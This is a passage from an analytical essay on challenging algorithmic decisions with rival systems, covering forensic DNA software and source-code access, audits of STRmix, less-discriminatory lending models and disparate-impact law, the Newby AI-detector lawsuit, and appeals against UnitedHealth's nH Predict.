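The number of false inclusions did not change, but five in the second column were new, and five from the first had disappeared. Some of the remaining false inclusions also became stronger. The function therefore did less damage overall than its discovery might suggest. Matthews and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the number of affected samples modest. But a defendant facing one of the five new false inclusions would have had no way to know that the evidence existed only because of an undisclosed change.

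A New Jersey appeals court drew on the history of FST in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which prosecutors relied on TrueAllele. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered to show the defence the source code under an agreement with a $1 million penalty for a breach. The court instead ordered access to the code and development documents under a protective order. It reasoned that a judge could not realistically find that the program carried out its scientific method properly unless the defence's experts could look for bugs. Other courts have disagreed. In 2015, after prosecutors challenged a trial judge's order, a California appeals court let Cybergenetics keep TrueAllele's code secret from the defendant, Martell Chubbs.

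Brandon Garrett, who also worked on the fingerprint experiment, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin go further in *The Right to a Glass Box*. They argue that governments should use interpretable models, whose reasoning a person can follow, unless they can justify a secret or incomprehensible one. The usual justification is accuracy, but Rudin and others have found that simple models are often as accurate on ordinary tables of data. For example, one rule predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score that American courts use.

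Someone facing that rule can discover without a rival system that a clerk has entered four prior offences instead of three, and can see how the mistake affects the result. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found an error in his COMPAS form after the state denied him parole, but he could not show how much it had changed his score because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

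The argument is strong for credit, fraud and parole decisions, which mostly use tables of data. It is weaker for faces and voices, where the most accurate systems are usually large neural networks. DNA programs are in between. Their developers publish the main equations, and an expert can examine the weight the program gives each genotype, but nobody can follow thousands of simulated steps by hand. An interpretable rule can also be wrong. For example, a bank can use a rule that every applicant understands and still refuse many people who would have repaid.

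### What inspection finds and what comparison finds

Running a rival program in a single case would probably not have exposed FST's hidden function. The function usually changed the result only modestly, and two sound DNA programs often differ by as much as a factor of ten. An expert who saw such a gap would have had no reason to suspect missing data. The comparison also could not have shown that the office had changed its method without telling the commission, and a judge may care about that as much as the size of the error.

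But comparing two programs' results can reveal weaknesses that a code reviewer could easily miss. EuroForMix tends to give non-contributors likelihood ratios near 1 because of how its method handles uncertainty, which could happen even if its code had no bugs. A second analyst's run on a rival program can also expose a poor choice by the first analyst, such as assuming too few contributors, if the second analyst decides independently. For models that learn from data, such as many fraud detectors, the source code may reveal little because the behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Outsiders can learn more by running these models on test cases.

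Reading code is also slow. In *Pickett*, Perlin said that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, and that at ten lines an hour a reviewer would need eight and a half years. Experts don't normally give every line the same attention, so his figure exaggerates the problem. But a reviewer still needs to know where to look, and if two programs disagree sharply at one locus, she can start with the parts of the code that handle the peaks there.

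Matthews and colleagues needed both methods to understand FST. The experts found the function by reading the code, but learning how often it mattered required running the two versions on known samples. A court could reverse that sequence by treating a large, unexplained conflict with a validated rival program as a reason to order inspection of the code. But a defendant should not have to produce such a conflict first, because the worst faults may leave no visible sign in her case.

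### Why an audit may not replace either

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a 2026 study by Angela Jin and her co-authors, gives reasons for caution if a laboratory argues that defendants need neither a rival program nor the code because it has already audited its software. The researchers examined ASB 018, an American standard for validating DNA software, and five laboratories' reports on STRmix from four agencies. With a generous reading, all five reports could meet the standard, including three finished before it existed.

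These audits are meant partly to establish which kinds of sample a laboratory can analyse reliably. None of the five reports set a limit based on the errors found, for instance by ruling out five-person mixtures with very little DNA. Some laboratories decided to call weak ratios inconclusive, but an analyst could still report a strong ratio that is wrong. In the Maryland state police's tests, STRmix wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and wrongly excluded up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected", but it had never said what rates it would consider unacceptable.

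The standard allows this because it calls for laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but doesn't define a failing result. A laboratory can therefore test the software and its users separately. Two of the audits ran STRmix with the true number of contributors, which analysts don't know in real cases. One New York audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures.

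Stated limits on the samples for which a system has been validated would help defendants. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. A defendant who can make this argument doesn't need another system's output. Without a stated limit, her expert has to work out the range from the test data, and validation reports often omit the necessary details. One report described the likelihood ratios for non-contributors as very low or zero but did not list them, although its plots showed several false positives.

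Five reports are a small sample when 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and Jin and her co-authors chose the most permissive reading of the standard to see what it would allow. Two of the co-authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify about such software and also worked on the FST study. But readers can check for themselves whether the limits are missing from the reports. This matters in court because judges rely on compliance with the standard. In *United States v. Anderson*, a judge counted compliance in favour of admitting a DNA program.

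### Whether rival systems favour the richer party

An insurer can pay for several rival systems and experts to explain them, while a claimant may struggle to pay for one. Unequal access to experts can decide a criminal case. Anthony Ray Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that Alabama would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert to challenge the bullet evidence in his 1986 murder trial, so he hired one he knew was inadequate. The jury convicted Hinton, and he spent nearly 30 years on death row. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the US Supreme Court found that the lawyer's mistake was unreasonable. The state dropped the case the next year after its own experts could not match the bullets to the gun.

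Opening the challenged system also costs money, since someone has to read the code, but it helps more people than running a rival system on one sample, which mainly helps the person who paid for it. Once Caproni released FST's code, everyone the program had implicated could use what the experts had found.

Cheap general-purpose AI models reduce the gap in some ways. A defendant's lawyer can use one to search hundreds of pages of validation reports for a five-person mixture, turn a published formula into a working program, or look for suspicious functions in source code. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years was for a human reader. People without lawyers are already using these tools. According to Wilbur, a small claims judge told Kathryn Manning, a lawyer on the Ontario committee's AI subcommittee, that AI-generated material was arriving increasingly often, and that some of it was better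 written but raised doubts about accuracy.

These models help more with finding a weakness than with proving the opposite result. A chatbot's estimate of a likelihood ratio would be unvalidated, and an expert who could not explain it would have the same trouble as Ranson in *Weber*. Lauwers has noticed that lawyers who rely passively on AI often can't explain their answers when judges press them. A protective order may also forbid a lawyer from uploading secret code to an outside company's model. The richer party can use the same models, along with better experts to check their output.

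Public money would reduce the imbalance more directly. A government could pay an independent laboratory to run several validated programs for defendants who can't afford them, or, as Matthews and colleagues recommend, make open access a condition of buying forensic software. It would also need to require that devices and laboratories keep their raw data, because even a free and accurate rival system can't check the original result without it.

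## Rival models against automated decisions in lending, universities and insurance

A bank, university or insurer that relies on an algorithm usually holds the data, makes the decision and hears the first complaint about it. The use of a rival system differs in each setting. In a discrimination claim against a lender, a second model can be the proof the law requires. A student accused of using AI can offer a different detector's result in response. A patient contesting an insurer's decision is more likely to use AI to write the appeal than to produce a competing answer.

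### Less discriminatory lending models

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a policy which looks neutral does more harm to a protected group without sufficient reason, even if nobody intended it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last report of a law firm that monitored an online lender, breaks a disparate-impact case into three questions:

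1. Does the model cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that still serves that need?

A claimant who reaches the third question can win by producing another model, without showing that the bank misjudged her or that its model is inaccurate.

Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. If the bank lent to all of them, 780 would repay and 220 would default.

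| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in group A | 640 (80%) | 608 (76%) |
| Approvals in group B | 100 (50%) | 132 (66%) |
| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 10 points |
| Approved applicants who repay | 690 | 690 |
| Approved applicants who default | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |

Each model makes 140 mistakes, approving 50 people who default and refusing 90 who would have repaid. If the loans are similar in size, the bank should earn about the same with either model, so it will struggle to explain why it needs the one with the larger gap.

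The alternative model approves 32 more people from group B and 32 fewer from group A. In both groups, 28 of the 32 would repay. The bank can fairly object that switching would deny loans to 28 creditworthy people in group A, but the current model denies loans to 28 creditworthy people in group B whom the alternative would approve.

Pairs like this can exist because equally accurate models tend to disagree about particular people, a tendency called model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that a lender found liable may have to adopt the rival model, which can therefore be the remedy as well as the proof.

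Unlike the bank in the example, a real bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to, so it would have no repayment record for most of the extra applicants the alternative approves. The claimant's model is therefore least tested where it differs from the bank's. The bank could find out whether such applicants repay by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some defaults, and a claimant can't run that experiment.

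### How accurate the alternative has to be

Upstart decides on consumer loans with a machine-learning model that uses data on borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using such data could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax would have access to data that an outside claimant would rarely see.

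The monitor, Relman Colfax, found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants but no evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race. The gap in approval rates alone did not prove a violation, and the firm had often found such a gap for at least one protected group in other lenders' models. It then looked for alternative models and found one that would have reduced the gap and would probably have been viable.

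Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt the alternative model because, Relman Colfax explains, the company had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended applying the same tests to later versions. A claimant without the lender's cooperation would take even longer, and might finish her alternative after the lender had retired the model she was challenging.

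The two sides also disagreed about what counts as equal performance. The monitor argued that nobody knows exactly how accurate a model will be, so an alternative that is likely to perform within the current model's range of uncertainty should qualify. Upstart replied that this approach would reduce accuracy too much. It offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the improvements the company claimed.

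In the lending example, testing the current model on 1,000 applicants measures its 86% accuracy to within about two percentage points. An alternative that scored 85% would fall inside that range, but it would fail a rule requiring exactly equal accuracy. If the bank tested its model on 100,000 applicants, the range would shrink to about 0.2 points and the alternative would fall outside it. The monitor's approach therefore gives lenders a reason to test thoroughly. A lender could still object that the range is too generous, because testing both models on the same applicants measures the difference between them more precisely than it measures either one alone.

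The monitor conceded that a court might require a less discriminatory model to match the current model's measured performance, but warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt one. That seems right, since a lender normally picked its current model because it scored well on the chosen measure, and few rivals will match that score exactly.

Other lenders are less strict. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that few apply a rigid rule, but describes three that recur. Some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model, some use the current model's confidence interval, and some accept any alternative that outperforms an earlier version of their own system. The last rule is sensible, because a lender that used the earlier version can hardly call a better model inadequate. The Upstart dispute ended without a ruling, so it gives courts no standard to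 follow.

### Who has to search for it

The third step traditionally falls to the claimant, who has neither the lender's data nor its model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of model multiplicity, an algorithm with a disparate impact will nearly always have a less discriminatory alternative, and that the business is much better placed than the claimant to find it. It concludes that businesses should have a legal duty to make reasonable efforts to search for such alternatives.

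The claim that less discriminatory models exist is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much less discriminatory they are. A model that narrows a 30-point gap to 29 points is less discriminatory and may be easy to find, but for a given lender there may be no model that narrows the gap to 10 points without losing accuracy. Finding out requires a search using that lender's data, which supports the paper's conclusion even if the gains turn out to be smaller than "nearly all cases" suggests.

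New Jersey goes further than a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), a lender in a housing or home lending case must show that no such alternative exists, whereas a worker who challenges an employer's policy must still show that one does. The lender can do this by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice. Either side needs empirical evidence, so it would not be enough for a claimant to guess that a fairer model exists or for a lender simply to deny it.

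The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the state's reason is partly that claimants cannot examine lenders' standards and automated tools. This bears directly on premise 5. A home-loan applicant in New Jersey can make the lender account for alternatives that she cannot build herself. The lender, however, has little reason to look hard for a model whose existence would make it lose the case. The claimant may rebut the lender's evidence, but she would need some of the lender's data to show that a better search would have found such a model.

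New Jersey also dropped the words "equally effective" from its description of the alternative. According to Mayer Brown, a lender may now be liable even if the alternative is less efficient or more costly. The 85% model from the example would be more likely to qualify as an alternative in New Jersey than under a rule that requires equal effectiveness.

### The federal retreat and what remains

Much of the federal law behind these claims has changed since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The main lending statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, traces the "effects test" in the Act's regulations back to 1977. The bureau removed the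 test in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026), and the change took effect on 21 July (CFPB, 2026). Two days later, the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard for schools (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

Mortgage borrowers keep some federal protection, because the Fair Housing Act is a separate statute and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will most affect credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small business credit. Upstart's unsecured consumer loans are in that group, so the bureau would no longer pursue a case like the one that led to the monitorship.

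State law still covers many of these loans. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that federal law generally does not override state fair lending laws, and that New Jersey's courts had applied disparate impact for at least 20 years before the new rule. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce such protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

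In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, including that it had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), one variable, the average default rate at a borrower's college, had also made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. Earnest agreed to stop using it. Because of the settlement, no court tested the allegations. The announcement does not mention a complete rival model. The state targeted the lack of testing and a particular variable, which are easier to establish from outside.

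Both sides have gone to court over the law itself. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

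The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey in September to block the state's new disparate-impact rule. It argues that lenders can most safely avoid liability under the rule by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It also complains that claimants can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. No judge had ruled when Romero (2026) reported the suit in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

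The bankers' main argument applies whenever a rival model is used as proof. In the lending example, neither model needs an applicant's race as an input, but a bank that adopts the alternative because of its smaller gap has chosen it for its effect on racial groups. Supporters can answer that the bank is dropping a harmful policy it never needed. If courts reject that answer, they will weaken the third step, because nobody can identify a less discriminatory model without comparing its effects on different groups.

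### One AI-text detector against two others

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, ran it through the detector Turnitin, which rated it 100% AI-generated. Oelze then reported him for an academic integrity violation. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and one made by Grammarly, and he told the university that both detectors gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it.

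Adelphi University's integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, found against Newby, sent him to a plagiarism workshop and then denied his appeal. Newby sued, and in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record.

Marber's main reason was an email that had nothing to do with how well any detector works. After LaCombe's decision, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and advised him to write back that he disagreed and had not used AI. Marber held that this email at least undermined the charge, which left the university's decision without a valid basis. One could read the email more narrowly, as procedural advice from a professor who was still suspicious.

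Marber also faulted the university for not letting Newby consult an adviser of his choice and for allowing LaCombe to rule on an appeal against his own decision. LaCombe had "failed to even consider" the two detectors' results, although the university's code promised a meaningful hearing and a finding based on most of the relevant information.

The ruling therefore supports a limited form of premise 1. Marber did not say which detector was right. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted rationally and substantially followed its own rules, so a university that examined the rival results and gave a sensible reason for trusting Turnitin might have satisfied her on that point. The ruling contains no finding that Newby had not used AI to cheat, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports one. The ruling is also a trial-level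 decision, despite the court's name, and does not bind other judges.

The conflict between the detectors was weak evidence about who wrote the essay. The ruling does not indicate how often any of them is wrong about essays like Newby's. Oelze had suspected him of using Grammarly's writing tool, which makes the result from Grammarly's detector harder to interpret. A company may be unusually good at recognising its own software's output, or it may prefer not to flag its customers. Tests on essays of known authorship would help to show which.

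Turnitin's result had similar limits. Newsday reports that the company advertises accuracy of 96% or higher, depending on the text, and describes its detector as one tool among several. If the detector wrongly flagged 4% of honest essays, it would flag 400 out of 10,000. Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was reliable and that Oelze had also relied on the essay's content and his experience grading thousands of papers.

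A student's choice of rival detector raises a difficulty that DNA evidence does not, because the accused student produced the sample and may have tested it in advance. A student who cheats can edit AI-written text until it passes free detectors, but he may have no access to the one his university uses. We would then expect Turnitin to flag the text and free detectors to clear it, but we would expect the same results for an honest student whose work Turnitin has wrongly flagged. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Newby tested his work this way, and his parents ran their checks to answer the accusation. But a university that gave free detectors much weight would reward the more careful cheats. Drafts, or an account from the tutor who helped Newby, would be harder to fake.

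Getting a hearing was harder for Newby than getting the rival results. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, and the ruling came almost 15 months after he handed in the essay. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* presents *Newby* as an example of a student winning a lawsuit over an accusation of AI use. Few families could afford such a lawsuit over a workshop, though Newby also risked expulsion if the university found a second violation.

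### Appeals against an insurer's algorithm

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued its owner, UnitedHealth, in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported their allegation that the insurer used a flawed AI program to deny care to older people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. The class could include thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

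The complaint alleges that 90% of appealed denials are reversed. Summaries of the lawsuit often report this figure as the AI's error rate, which is a different measure. People who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than people who don't, and a reversal may depend on documents the insurer had not seen earlier.

KFF, a health policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of appealed denials of prior authorisation in 2023, but that patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of denials. Out of 1,000 denials, that is roughly 120 appeals and 98 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 880 denials were wrong. They also cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved, so they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

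*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, because its plan documents said clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. Neither step decided whether the allegations are true.

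In the surviving claims, as in *Newby*, the challengers made progress by comparing what the institution did with what it had promised in its own documents. The families can win on that ground without a rival model and without showing that nH Predict was inaccurate. The internal information may show how far the company's staff departed from the tool's estimates, which no second system could reveal.

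A patient who needs care now can't wait for a lawsuit, but she can use a general-purpose AI model to write her appeal. Within minutes, it can read the denial letter, find the plan's conditions for coverage, match each one to her medical records and draft a reply. The model supplies the argument, and the evidence comes from the records, her doctor and any research the appeal cites, so whoever decides the appeal can check each point against those sources. The patient should do this first, because language models sometimes invent citations, and one false reference could discredit an otherwise sound appeal.

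A competing prediction would add much less than the patient's own records. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days of nursing care and a rival model estimates 30. Both estimates are based on how patients like her tend to recover. If her notes from day 16 show that she still can't stand without help, they are better evidence than either estimate because they record her own recovery.

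A high success rate would not show that AI-written appeals succeed more often than ordinary ones. A service that won 80% of its appeals would do no better than Medicare Advantage patients and doctors did in 2023. It might also raise its success rate by turning away weak cases. A fair test would randomly assign patients with similar denials to AI help or ordinary help and compare how often the denials are reversed.

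AI could do more good by increasing the number of appeals than by improving their wording. If it led 100 of the 880 people who accepted their denials to appeal instead, and half succeeded, there would be 50 more reversals for every 1,000 denials. The assumed success rate is lower than 82% because people with strong cases may already be more likely to appeal.

### How the premises fare in each setting

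The five premises were written for a challenger who offers one system's answer against another's. Only the student's dispute has that form.

| Premise | Alternative lending model | Other AI-text detectors | AI-written insurance appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The decider will hear it | Yes, where disparate-impact law still applies | *Newby* supports this, if the university's rules promise a hearing | Yes, as part of an ordinary appeal |
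| 2. Disagreement is evidence of error | Not needed | Weak without known error rates | Not needed |
| 3. The systems make different mistakes | Not needed | Unknown | Matters little if the decider checks the records |
| 4. The decider can tell which is right | Can compare accuracy and approval gaps, but the standard is disputed | Rarely | Often, from the medical records |
| 5. The challenger can get the data and a system | Rarely, unless the lender must do the search | Easily | Usually, for her own records |

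In the lending claim, the court compares two totals for each model, mistakes and approvals by group, and both can be measured on the same data. This avoids the hardest questions about disagreement, because the court doesn't have to decide which model is right about any particular applicant. But the claimant needs far more data than a student or patient does.

A lending claimant may also win her case without getting a loan. In the example, the alternative model still refuses 68 of the 200 applicants in group B. If she is one of them, she has shown that the bank could have treated her group more fairly, but the model she relied on would refuse her too.
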